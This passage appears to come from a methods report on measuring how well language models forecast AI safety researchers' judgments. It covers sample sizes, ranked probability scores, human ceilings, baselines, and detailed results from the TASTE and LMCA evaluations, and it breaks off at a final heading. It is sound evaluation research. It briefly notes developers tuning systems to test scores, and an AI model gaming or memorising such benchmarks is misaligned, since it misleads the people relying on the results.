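A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 60% has an interval of about 50% to 70%, and the predictor could be quite good or no better than chance. The team would need about 195 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a predictor with a true accuracy of 60% from a coin toss, and about 780 if the true accuracy were 55%. Halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also uses this relationship.

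These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals. A predictor that overrates one proposal will tend to fail on every pair in which that proposal should lose. Even if the proposals were spread as evenly as possible across the pairs, each pair would share a proposal with about 5.5 others on average. If success on two pairs that share a proposal has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.55, and the interval around 60% widens to about 48% to 72%, as if there were only 59 independent pairs.

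The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and uneven reuse of proposals makes matters worse. Before Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. When proposals recur, the team should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole proposals, with all their pairs, rather than individual pairs.

With a fixed budget, the team also has to choose between more questions and more respondents per question. Suppose it wants to know whether the predictor overestimates agreement on average, and the predictor's real error varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 12 points. With sixty respondents, chance adds up to 6.5 points of noise to each observed share. If the noise is independent across questions, the standard error of the average error is:

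| Questions | Respondents per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 120 | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 60 | 2.2 points |

Doubling the respondents barely reduces the standard error, and even an unlimited number would only bring it down to 2.7 points. More respondents make the estimates for the same twenty questions more precise, but the team wants to know how the predictor performs on questions outside the test. The advantage of adding questions instead is a little smaller if the same people answer all of them, because an unusually optimistic panel would push many answers in the same direction.

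*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. By contrast, *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether a language model can stand in for a human rater, recommends at least 100 items and uses panels of just three ratings in its experiments. The right number of ratings per item depends largely on what the team wants to measure. Three people may be enough to check a simple judgment when raters mostly agree, but they can't show how a divided field splits across a five-point scale. For forecasts of the full spread, a few dozen respondents per question seems a sensible minimum, and beyond that the money is usually better spent on more questions.

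### A small pool of researchers

A test with 100 questions and sixty answers to each needs 6,000 answers. At two minutes per question, a researcher would need more than three hours to answer all 100 questions, and many would give up or start clicking at random. Paid respondents in the IZA study had only six choices to make, yet the study excluded 595 of the 3,746 people in the first wave for spending less than thirty seconds on at least one choice.

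Giving each researcher a random twenty of the questions would keep the form manageable, but the test would then need 300 researchers. For comparison, Berg and colleagues' alignment survey had about 125, and MATS, one of the field's main training programmes, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. If 125 researchers answered twenty questions each, their 2,500 answers would cover about 42 questions with sixty answers each, or 100 questions with 25 each. On the assumptions above, the standard error of the average error would be 2.1 points with 42 questions and 1.6 with 100. The larger set is better for detecting a general bias, though 25 answers would give only a rough estimate of the spread on each question.

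In such a small field, readers can also easily work out who gave which answer. A table that lists a respondent as a company employee with ten years' experience in interpretability may describe just one person. That person may answer more cautiously next time, and anyone who identifies them can find their posts and add those to the predictor's prompt. Baig and colleagues reported their ten researchers' ratings under code numbers and share the data only on request. For a larger panel, the organiser can publish overall percentages and leave out any subgroup with fewer than, say, five people.

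Researchers' willingness to answer surveys also limits how often the team can test. Once an organiser publishes the answers, future models may train on them, and even unpublished answers become less useful for testing as developers adjust their systems to improve the score. If the pool can supply 100 new questions a year and each test uses 25, the team gets four tests on unseen questions a year to share among all predictors, prompts and model versions. It can make the questions last longer by scoring several predictors on the same day and withholding results for individual questions until it retires the batch. Publishing the retired batches lets outsiders check the scoring. The team can't stop collecting answers after one good result, because a new model version or a shift in expert opinion can make that result obsolete. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026)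 argues that a sample can reveal the gap between predictions and real opinion only if the validity still comes from human answers.

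## Scoring a forecast against experts who disagree

Marking a forecast right if it named the side that most of the panel took works when nearly everyone agrees, but the result depends heavily on luck when experts split. Suppose 55% of a field would say yes to a question, and a predictor knows this exactly. A random panel of sixty will produce a yes majority only about 74% of the time, so the organiser would record a miss or a tie on about one such question in four. Marking by majority also gives a forecast of 51% the same credit as a forecast of 95%, though a safety team would act on them very differently.

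A forecast can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other without using any information about the individual case. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two independent committees each. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached the same decision on 77.0% of them. A predictor that rejected every paper would have matched a committee's decision 77.3% of the time.

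### The ranked probability score

The *ranked probability score* compares the whole forecast spread with the whole spread of answers, and it takes the order of the answers into account. Start at one end of the scale and add up the panel's shares to get a cumulative share at each point. Do the same for the forecast, then square the differences and add them up. In the running example, the predictor forecast 5, 20, 15, 45 and 15%:

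| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Midpoint | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, share | 10% | 25% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| Panel, cumulative | 10% | 35% | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| Forecast, cumulative | 5% | 25% | 40% | 85% | 100% |
| Difference (points) | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Forecast: 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0² + 0² = 0.0225
Uniform guess (20% for each answer): 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0² = 0.025

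Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. Some authors divide the sum by the number of answers minus one, which would turn 0.0225 into about 0.0056, so a report should give the formula.

The score depends on the order of the answers because it uses cumulative shares. If an otherwise perfect forecast moves ten percentage points from "agree" to "strongly agree", one cumulative share changes and the penalty is 0.01. If it moves the same ten points to "strongly disagree", three cumulative shares change and the penalty is 0.03. A Brier score summed over the five separate answers would give a penalty of 0.02 in both cases.

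Like the Brier score, this score is proper. Let P be the true cumulative share at some point of the scale among everyone who would answer if invited, F the forecast of it, and n the number of people on the panel. The expected contribution of that point to the score is (F − P)² + P(1 − P)/n, which is smallest when F equals P. The second term is sampling noise, and no forecaster can remove it. If the population's shares were the same as the panel's, the noise with sixty respondents would add up to:

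(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 60 ≈ 0.0116

So even a perfect forecast of the population would score about 0.0116 on average, roughly half of what the predictor scored. A second panel of sixty, used as a forecast of the first, would average about 0.0232, because both panels contain noise. On this question the predictor did about as well as a repeat of the survey would be expected to do, but the uniform guess did nearly as well, which makes the result less impressive.

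The predictor's lead over the uniform guess is also far too small to show whether the predictor is any good. If one of the sixty researchers had chosen the midpoint instead of "agree", the predictor would have scored 0.0261 and the uniform guess 0.0219, so the uniform guess would have won. Random variation in who answers gives the gap between the two scores a standard deviation of about 0.046, eighteen times the gap itself. Averaged over a hundred independent questions like this one, the standard deviation would still be 0.0046, nearly twice the gap.

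### The human ceiling

The *human ceiling* is the best score a predictor can expect, given how far experts disagree with one another and with themselves. For an error score such as this one, it is a minimum, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) calls it the human floor. The paper estimates it by comparing two separate groups of people on the same measure it applies to the model. This corresponds to the 0.0232 above, because the paper's simulated respondents are also a finite sample. A predictor that states percentages directly has no sampling noise of its own, so its limit is 0.0116.

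Many studies report a correlation between forecasts and answers instead. The limit then comes from *reliability*, the share of the variation in the answers that would reappear if other experts, or the same experts on another day, answered again. Write the observed answer to a question as Y = T + E, where T is the part that would reappear and E is noise unrelated to the forecast. The noise adds to the variation in Y but not to what Y has in common with the forecast, so:

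correlation(forecast, Y) = correlation(forecast, T) × √reliability

Since no correlation can exceed 1, a forecast's correlation with the observed answers can't exceed the square root of their reliability. Reliability can be estimated as the correlation between two independent sets of answers. This is how GPT-5.4 could beat human respondents in the IZA study of life preferences, where two people's choices correlated at only 0.22 but the limit for a predictor was √0.22, or 0.47.

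The 2021 NeurIPS experiment repeated one from 2014, which Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Together they are among the best measurements of how far AI researchers agree when they judge the same work:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected from random acceptance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
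| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | about 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Highest possible correlation with one committee | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The 2021 figure for split decisions slightly understates disagreement because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. The committees split on 26.6% of the 764 papers that both decided. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Agreement among three or four experts may therefore be weak evidence of what another three or four would think.

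The ceiling also depends on how many experts' scores are averaged to produce the target. If one expert's scores correlate with another's at r, the average of k independent experts has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The 2014 figure of 0.55 implies an r of about 0.29, assuming three reviewers per committee. The highest possible correlation is then 0.54 with one reviewer's scores, 0.74 with a committee's average and 0.98 with the average of sixty reviewers. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be close to the ceiling for forecasts of one reviewer's scores, but far below it for forecasts of a large panel's average.

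Cortes and Lawrence got a higher figure for single reviewers by fitting a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores. In the model, about half of the variation left after removing each reviewer's general leniency came from qualities that all reviewers saw, and half came from the individual reviewer's opinion. That implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers, which Cortes and Lawrence treat as consistent with the 0.55 between committees. But if single reviewers correlated at 0.50, committees of three should have correlated at about 0.75. The gap is possibly because reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which would make them look more reliable than independent reviewers are. Experts who have not talked to one another would therefore give a better estimate of the ceiling.

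People sometimes answer the same question differently at different times, which also limits how well their individual answers can be forecast. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a survey that asked about 2,000 Americans the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The paper found that 61.2% of the variation in how far each person's answer was from the question's average was stable, so no forecast could correlate with these deviations at more than √0.612, or 0.78. A language model given a detailed description of each person reached about 0.23, so this inconsistency was not the main reason it did badly. Researchers have also measured ceilings for alignment judgments, though on a much smaller scale.

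### Comparing people and models on one scale

A ceiling is useful only if the team calculates it with the same statistic as the predictor's score. Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from experts' standards, describes such a comparison in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). Its first application was AI-written news. Two experts independently labelled the same items, and the company measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The paper says that the automated judge is evaluated with the same statistic, so that the two can be compared. The published test results, however, use F1 for the judge, which combines how many of its labels were correct with how many of the correct labels it found:

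| Label | Two experts (alpha) | Judge against expert consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The judge's higher scores on three of the four labels do not show that it is more reliable than the experts, because F1, unlike alpha, does not correct for chance. Suppose 10 of 150 outlets are state-controlled. A judge that never applied the label would have an F1 of 0.90, averaged over both classes in proportion to their size, and an alpha of about zero. Forum AI's judge clearly did better than that, since its F1 was still 0.95 with both classes weighted equally, but the table still does not allow a comparison with the experts. The targets also differ, because the experts were compared with each other and the judge with a consensus in which a senior expert had already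 settled the disagreements.

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that forcing every item into one label hides ambiguity that may be meaningful. They also write that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", which applies to Forum AI's report on its own method too. For alignment forecasts, a fair comparison leaves out one panelist at a time and measures how well that person's answers match those of the remaining panelists. It then uses the same statistic to measure how well the predictor's answers match those of the same remaining panelists.

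### Baselines

The uniform guess is the weakest baseline that the team can put in the sealed file, but it does surprisingly well when a panel is as divided as the one in the running example. If the panel's shares had been 2, 5, 8, 45 and 40%, the uniform guess would have scored 0.38, and almost any informed forecast would have beaten it.

The average past answer is usually harder to beat. If the answers to earlier statements on the same scale had averaged 10, 20, 20, 35 and 15%, repeating those figures would have scored 0.0025 in the running example, far better than the predictor. Before averaging, the team has to reverse the scale for some statements so that "agree" always means the same thing, for example more worried about AI. Otherwise, answers to optimistic and pessimistic statements cancel out.

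*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this kind of baseline can be. Ten models predicted the answers to an unpublished 2010 survey in which Koreans said which instant noodles they would buy under twelve promotions. For the number of packs, using the answers pooled over all promotions as the forecast for each one gave an average error of 0.64 packs across the distribution, compared with 1.47 for the best model. The models did much better on the choice of brand, where the best one had less than a fifth of the baseline's error. The pooled answers came from the test itself, though, so this baseline had information that a real forecaster would lack.

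For a repeated question, the team can use the last survey's result as a baseline. This baseline is strong when opinion is stable but weak when opinion shifts as quickly as it has on AI timelines. Most new questions have no earlier result to use. This is true even in philosophy, where the debates are much older. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* asked 100 questions and its 2009 predecessor asked only 30, so at least 70 had no earlier result.

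The most informative baseline is what experts predict about their own colleagues. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) describes the best-known test, the PhilPapers Metasurvey. In the main survey, 931 philosophers from leading departments answered 30 questions, such as whether moral facts exist. In the Metasurvey, 216 philosophers from the same group estimated how their colleagues had answered. They greatly underestimated how many had chosen "other", which included "undecided" and "the question is too unclear". Bourget and Chalmers therefore removed those answers before comparing the rest.

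| Position | Philosophers' average estimate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% |
| There is an analytic–synthetic distinction | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| Scientific realism | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Physicalism about the mind | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The average individual estimate was off by 14.8 points. Assigning equal shares to every position would have been off by about 17 points on the forty results in the paper's full table, so individual philosophers did only slightly better than a uniform guess. Averaging the philosophers' estimates reduced the error on the same results to about 9 points. An alignment team should therefore compare its predictor with the average of panelists' guesses rather than with a typical panelist's guess.

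On sixteen questions, the philosophers correctly expected a majority but underestimated its size, and on four they picked the wrong leading view. They also underestimated the popularity of their own positions, by 2.5 points on average. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* found similar mistakes among AI researchers, who greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought that benchmarks were useful or that scaling could solve real-world problems.

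Experts might predict more accurately if they had an incentive. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* explains that Bourget and Chalmers considered a prize for the most accurate philosopher but decided against it because it might encourage people to guess when they had no idea. People who know a process well can sometimes predict its results. Before the 2014 NeurIPS results came out, Cortes forecast 25% split decisions, Lawrence 20% and a public forecasting site about 30%. The actual figure was 25.9%, but one accurate forecast proves little about the forecaster's skill, whether the forecaster is a person or a model.

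### What each score rewards

Cooper and colleagues used two scores for ratings of critiques, and both could also serve for forecasts of expert opinion. Their pairwise ranking error checks whether the model puts two critiques of the same text in the same order as the human rater. A wrong order adds more to the error when the human saw a large difference between the two. This suits a team that wants to know which of several safety arguments researchers find most convincing. The score doesn't measure whether the predicted levels are accurate, so a predictor that forecasts 70% and 90% agreement when the real figures are 40% and 60% gets a perfect ranking score.

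Their other main score is a weighted average of absolute errors, which would penalise that predictor by thirty points on each question. It measures levels, but a consistently harsh or generous model can do badly even if its ordering is excellent, so Cooper and colleagues note that it may be necessary to recalibrate models first. Absolute error also rewards a forecaster for naming the median of what it expects, with no credit for describing the uncertainty around it. Neither score reveals whether a forecast captured the disagreement among experts. The running example makes this easy to see:

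| Forecast | Error in the average (1–5 scale) | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's forecast | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| Uniform guess | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 80% midpoint, 20% "agree" | 0 | 0.245 |

The last forecast gets the average exactly right, but its ranked probability score is about ten times worse than that of the uniform guess.

Different scores for whole distributions can also give conflicting results. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared simulated answers to security surveys with those of human experts. The models scored well on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of overlap between distributions, but consistently worse on a chi-square score, which penalizes errors on rare answers more heavily. They reproduced the general shape but gave too much weight to answers that few experts chose. A team that had already seen the results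 could choose the score that made its forecast look best, so the choice of score belongs in the sealed file too.

### The right average with too little disagreement

Language models often make the mistake in the last row of that table, especially when asked to play one respondent at a time. The closest evidence to alignment comes from *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026), in which seven models answered 100 philosophical questions as individual philosophers. The variance within groups was 1.8 to 3.6 times lower than among real philosophers, so the standard deviation was about 53% to 75% as large. A safety team relying on such a simulation could easily conclude that experts had settled a question that still divided them.

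Studies of the general public mostly find that simulated answers vary less than human ones. Ahn and colleagues found that the spread of the models' answers was 49% to 63% of the human spread in three datasets, but 99% in a fourth, on American politics. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated samples always understated the variance of opinion in the World Values Survey. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer about abortion in 40% of real demographic subgroups and 80% of simulated ones. Studies that check only average answers can easily miss such errors, and Ahn and colleagues found that 35 of 52 studies that applied simulated respondents had checked only averages.

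Newer models still have this problem. Bang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026, and on one survey the spread of its answers within each American political party was 41% of the human figure, the lowest of the three models they tried. Its answers to unrelated questions were also 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. In an alignment panel, simulated researchers who expect AI systems to develop goals would then also agree on nearly everything else. Raising the models' randomness or telling them to be diverse reduced these correlations but made the simulated people inconsistent. On one model, such methods cut the reliability of repeated answers to 33–59% of the human level.

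Letting simulated people talk to one another may worsen the false consensus. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of AI agents the initial answers of 100 human groups. In the two analyses that best corrected for differences in how people and agents took part, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups.

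A simpler remedy is to ask the model for the percentages directly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared this method with having models answer as individuals, using the General Social Survey. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.011 to 0.023 for directly stated distributions and 0.056 to 0.090 for individual answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that direct distributions were closer to the human ones in 77% of 1,680 cases. They were slightly too wide on average and tended to miss near-unanimity.

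The specification sheet for the running example already asks for percentages, so its forecasts could be too narrow or too wide. To find out, the team can divide the standard deviation of each forecast by that of the panel's answers. In the running example this gives 1.12 / 1.25, or 0.89. Chance could easily produce a ratio this far from 1 on a single question. If the ratio stays clearly below 1 over many questions, the team can widen later forecasts, provided it works out the correction on one set of questions and tests it on another.

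## How well models have predicted researchers' judgments so far

Two projects have compared language models' judgments with those of alignment researchers, and they give very different impressions of how well models do. In one, models predicted which of two research proposals a safety researcher preferred, and the best of nineteen models was right 60% of the time. In the other, models rated critiques of arguments against a detailed rubric. The best model of 2025 came fairly close to the main expert's ratings, though a second expert came closer. A safety team that knew only one of these results would probably trust its predictor too little or too much.

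### One confident rater per answer

For the first project, TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), Baig and colleagues started with 93 project proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired them, such as how to anticipate attacks on a monitoring system when nobody has designed tests for those attacks. For each question, the model then wrote 80 new proposals, graded them and, with some human feedback, narrowed them down to three. This produced 135 proposals for 45 questions.

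Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. A 1 meant a typical language model's idea, a 3 meant something a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Each then discussed the scores with one of the other three assigned to the same question and could revise them.

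When two researchers independently scored the same proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores, compared with the 0.29 implied for NeurIPS reviewers in 2014. Evaluating models against all of these preferences would mostly have measured noise.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference alone became the *gold label*, the answer that counts as correct. After they applied the limit on how often a proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

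Six of the ten researchers supplied gold labels, but three of them supplied 86% of the total (38, 27 and 14 labels). A model that predicted the field's typical judgments perfectly could therefore still score badly if those three researchers' opinions are unusual.

### Where the 77% comes from

To estimate human performance on the same pairs, Baig and colleagues used the ratings of the two researchers who had rated the same question but had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answer the same question, so these two researchers had scored both, and Baig and colleagues could compare their preferences directly with the label.

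The other 74 pairs combine proposals from different questions, which often had different raters. For these, Baig and colleagues drew one outside rater's score at random for each proposal and treated the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. Suppose the label favours proposal A over proposal B. A's outside raters gave it 4 and 2, and B's gave it 3 and 2. Two of the four possible draws agree with the label (4 against 3 and 4 against 2), one disagrees (2 against 3), and one is a tie, which doesn't count, so agreement on this pair is two out of three. Over the 85 pairs that produced anything other than ties, agreement was 77%.

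Agreement varies considerably with small changes in method. Four popular proposals appeared in so many pairs that Baig and colleagues had to drop some of those pairs, and agreement ranges from 70% to 82% when the pairs to drop are chosen at random. Agreement is 83% when the comparison uses only people who scored both proposals, but this could be calculated for only 50 pairs. Excluding the four popular proposals entirely leaves 52 pairs, with agreement of about 70%.

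The 77% figure could be too low or too high. Baig and colleagues think it is slightly too low, because some raters are harsher than others, so combining scores from two people adds noise. But they justified their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same set of ratings. Filters that raise agreement in one small dataset usually raise it a little less in the next, so a new group of researchers might well agree less.

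The 77% figure measures how well individual researchers' scores match a colleague's. Individual scores are noisy, so a predictor that accurately estimated researchers' average view could exceed 77%.

### Nineteen models and a coin toss

Baig and colleagues gave each model the two proposals and the raters' instructions, and asked for the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. The standard prompt included no information about that researcher's past ratings. They averaged each model's probabilities over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original question, and counted whichever proposal averaged above 50% as the model's choice.

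| Model | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question, shown (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |
| Average of all 19 models | 52% | 54% | 33% | 47% |

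(The column for different questions gives the scores with the questions shown.)

These overall scores look much like the results of guessing. If nineteen people tossed coins for 92 pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and on average the best would get about 60% and the worst about 40%. The nineteen models' scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points and range from 41% to 60%. Some of the differences may still be real, because models tend to make the same mistakes, and guessers who did so would have scores closer together. But the ranking makes little sense as a ranking of ability. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, did better than Opus 5, a far stronger one from July 2026. Newer models were not clearly better overall. The seven released in July 2026 scored between 48% and 59%, and the two from 2025 scored 54% and 56%.

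Baig and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which asked each model for its own view of which proposal was stronger instead of asking it to imitate the researcher. The nineteen models averaged 52% with either prompt. Some scored higher with the second prompt and others scored lower, with Opus 5 rising from 51% to 62%. On these pairs, at least, the models showed no sign of being able to separate a researcher's judgment from their own.

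### What changed the scores

Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. When it scored the proposals one at a time, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. Twelve points is a difference of eleven pairs, and with this many models, one could improve that much by luck. The gain in both formats makes luck less likely, but the two results aren't independent because they used the same pairs.

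Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments had mixed effects. Compared with the raters' instructions alone, adding examples raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66%, lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41% and left Fable 5 about the same. The models' written explanations often relied on habits they had noticed in a rater, such as giving low scores to projects that used synthetic data. Baig and colleagues consider this a flaw because they want to measure general research judgment. It would be legitimate when forecasting a known panel, since the predictor has to know the panelists' habits, but the more serious problem is that adding examples didn't reliably improve the predictions.

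Some models also gave different answers when nothing relevant had changed. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved Qwen3.7-Max's probability by 25 percentage points on average. Repeating the question in the same order moved it by 16 points, so much of the change was random. Fable 5's answers moved by about 4 points in both cases. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.46. Any team can run this check on its own predictor before paying for a panel.

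The models' clearest mistake was judging proposals by how well they answered the question that had inspired them. They often did this even though they saw the same instructions as the raters, which said to ignore how well the proposals answered the question and judge the ideas themselves. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations depended mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs and did not change it on the other pairs.

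This also shows how a model can do worse than chance. If it consistently rewards something the raters ignore, it can disagree with them more than half the time. However, the 33% average in the table is weaker evidence than an average over nineteen models would usually be, because all of them were tested on the same 18 pairs. Random guessing would get six or fewer of the 18 right about 12% of the time.

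Fable 5 did much better on the other 74 pairs, where it got 69% and the human figure is 76%. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but 69% is the best model's score on the easier part of the benchmark, with the more favourable of two prompts. With the questions hidden, Fable 5 got 61% on the same pairs.

The models' second mistake, which may be more useful to know about, was giving almost no weight to novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models to judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' preferences correlated only weakly with those judgments (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models judged more novel (0.36 to 0.51). Giving novelty more weight might therefore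 improve predictions, but this would need testing on new pairs because the finding comes from the same 92.

The proposals may also have made the test unusually hard. Opus 4.6 had already rejected most of what it wrote, leaving only proposals that a language model considered good. Similar models would have had more trouble choosing between them. They might agree with researchers more often on an unfiltered set that includes obviously poor ideas.

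### Ten minutes per proposal

Perhaps neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. For every fifteen proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes with a partner, or ten minutes per proposal. The models had only the text in the prompt, and even at high effort the leading ones typically wrote no more than a few thousand words before answering.

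More time would probably have resolved some of the researchers' disagreements. According to an automated analysis of their recorded discussions, 32% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, found the text confusing or didn't know about earlier work. An extra hour and a literature search could resolve many of those. Another 44% arose because the researchers had different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and disagreements like these can last for years.

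The objection is stronger for the models in one respect, because whether an idea is new depends on what others have published, which a model with a search tool could check. More thinking without new information didn't help most models. TASTE is therefore a reasonable test of how well models forecast ten-minute verdicts, but weak evidence of how well they forecast considered ones. The comparison with humans is also slightly unfair to the models, because every human score came from someone who had just discussed the proposals with a colleague.

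A low score on TASTE doesn't show that a model has poor research judgment, because the labels are opinions and nobody has carried out the projects. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured judgment by results. A model designed a series of experiments on each of eight open-ended AI problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, though the 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The model could learn from each experiment before planning the next, but a model forecasting a researcher's preference gets no such feedback.

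Models also seem to differ from researchers when they choose their own topics. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *IdeaTaste* that AI agents' proposals matched the broad directions that research communities later pursued, but were much further from the communities' concrete approaches. This fits the TASTE results, since proposals on the same question share a broad direction and differ mainly in the details.

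### Rating an argument against a rubric

The second project, from Cooper and colleagues, is the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of that text. The 2025 version has 951 critiques on topics such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. People wrote about half of them and models wrote the rest. Raters score how central the attacked point is, how strong the attack is, whether the critique's claims are correct, how clear the critique is, how much of it is irrelevant and whether it sticks to a single issue. They then give the critique an overall score from 0 to 1.

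One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a bad objection because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another critique addresses the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

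Cooper and colleagues' two error scores are both zero when a model matches the human perfectly. In the pairwise ranking error, if a human scored two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, reversing their order adds only 0.02 to the model's error, and tying them adds half as much. The other score, a weighted average of absolute errors, puts half its weight on the overall score. It multiplies strength by centrality before comparing the model with the human, because raters often can't tell whether a critique attacks a minor point well or a major point badly. If the human found a critique very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count.

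GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ordering. Random ordering gets half of the comparisons wrong on average, so GPT-5 got roughly three quarters of them right when comparisons with larger differences count for more. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones, as one would expect. Extra reasoning made little difference, reducing Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and increasing Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

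On the second kind of error, Cooper and colleagues could compare GPT-5 with other human raters. Everyone in the table below is compared with the first ratings of Emery Cooper, who rated almost the entire dataset:

| Second rater | Critiques that both people rated | Second rater's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
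| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5's error was 50% larger than Oesterheld's and 28% larger than Kastner's, though its uncertainty range overlaps with Kastner's. Using Emery Cooper's first ratings was important because she later rechecked only those that differed most from the strongest models' ratings, so her corrections could have moved her ratings mainly toward the models'.

A model might also rank critiques well partly by recognising writing style rather than quality, because the long critiques that the raters wrote themselves are nearly always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. The models were much worse at predicting critiques' absolute scores than at ranking them. Measured by squared error on the overall score, only a few leading models beat the baseline of giving every critique the dataset's average, a little over 0.3.

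### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

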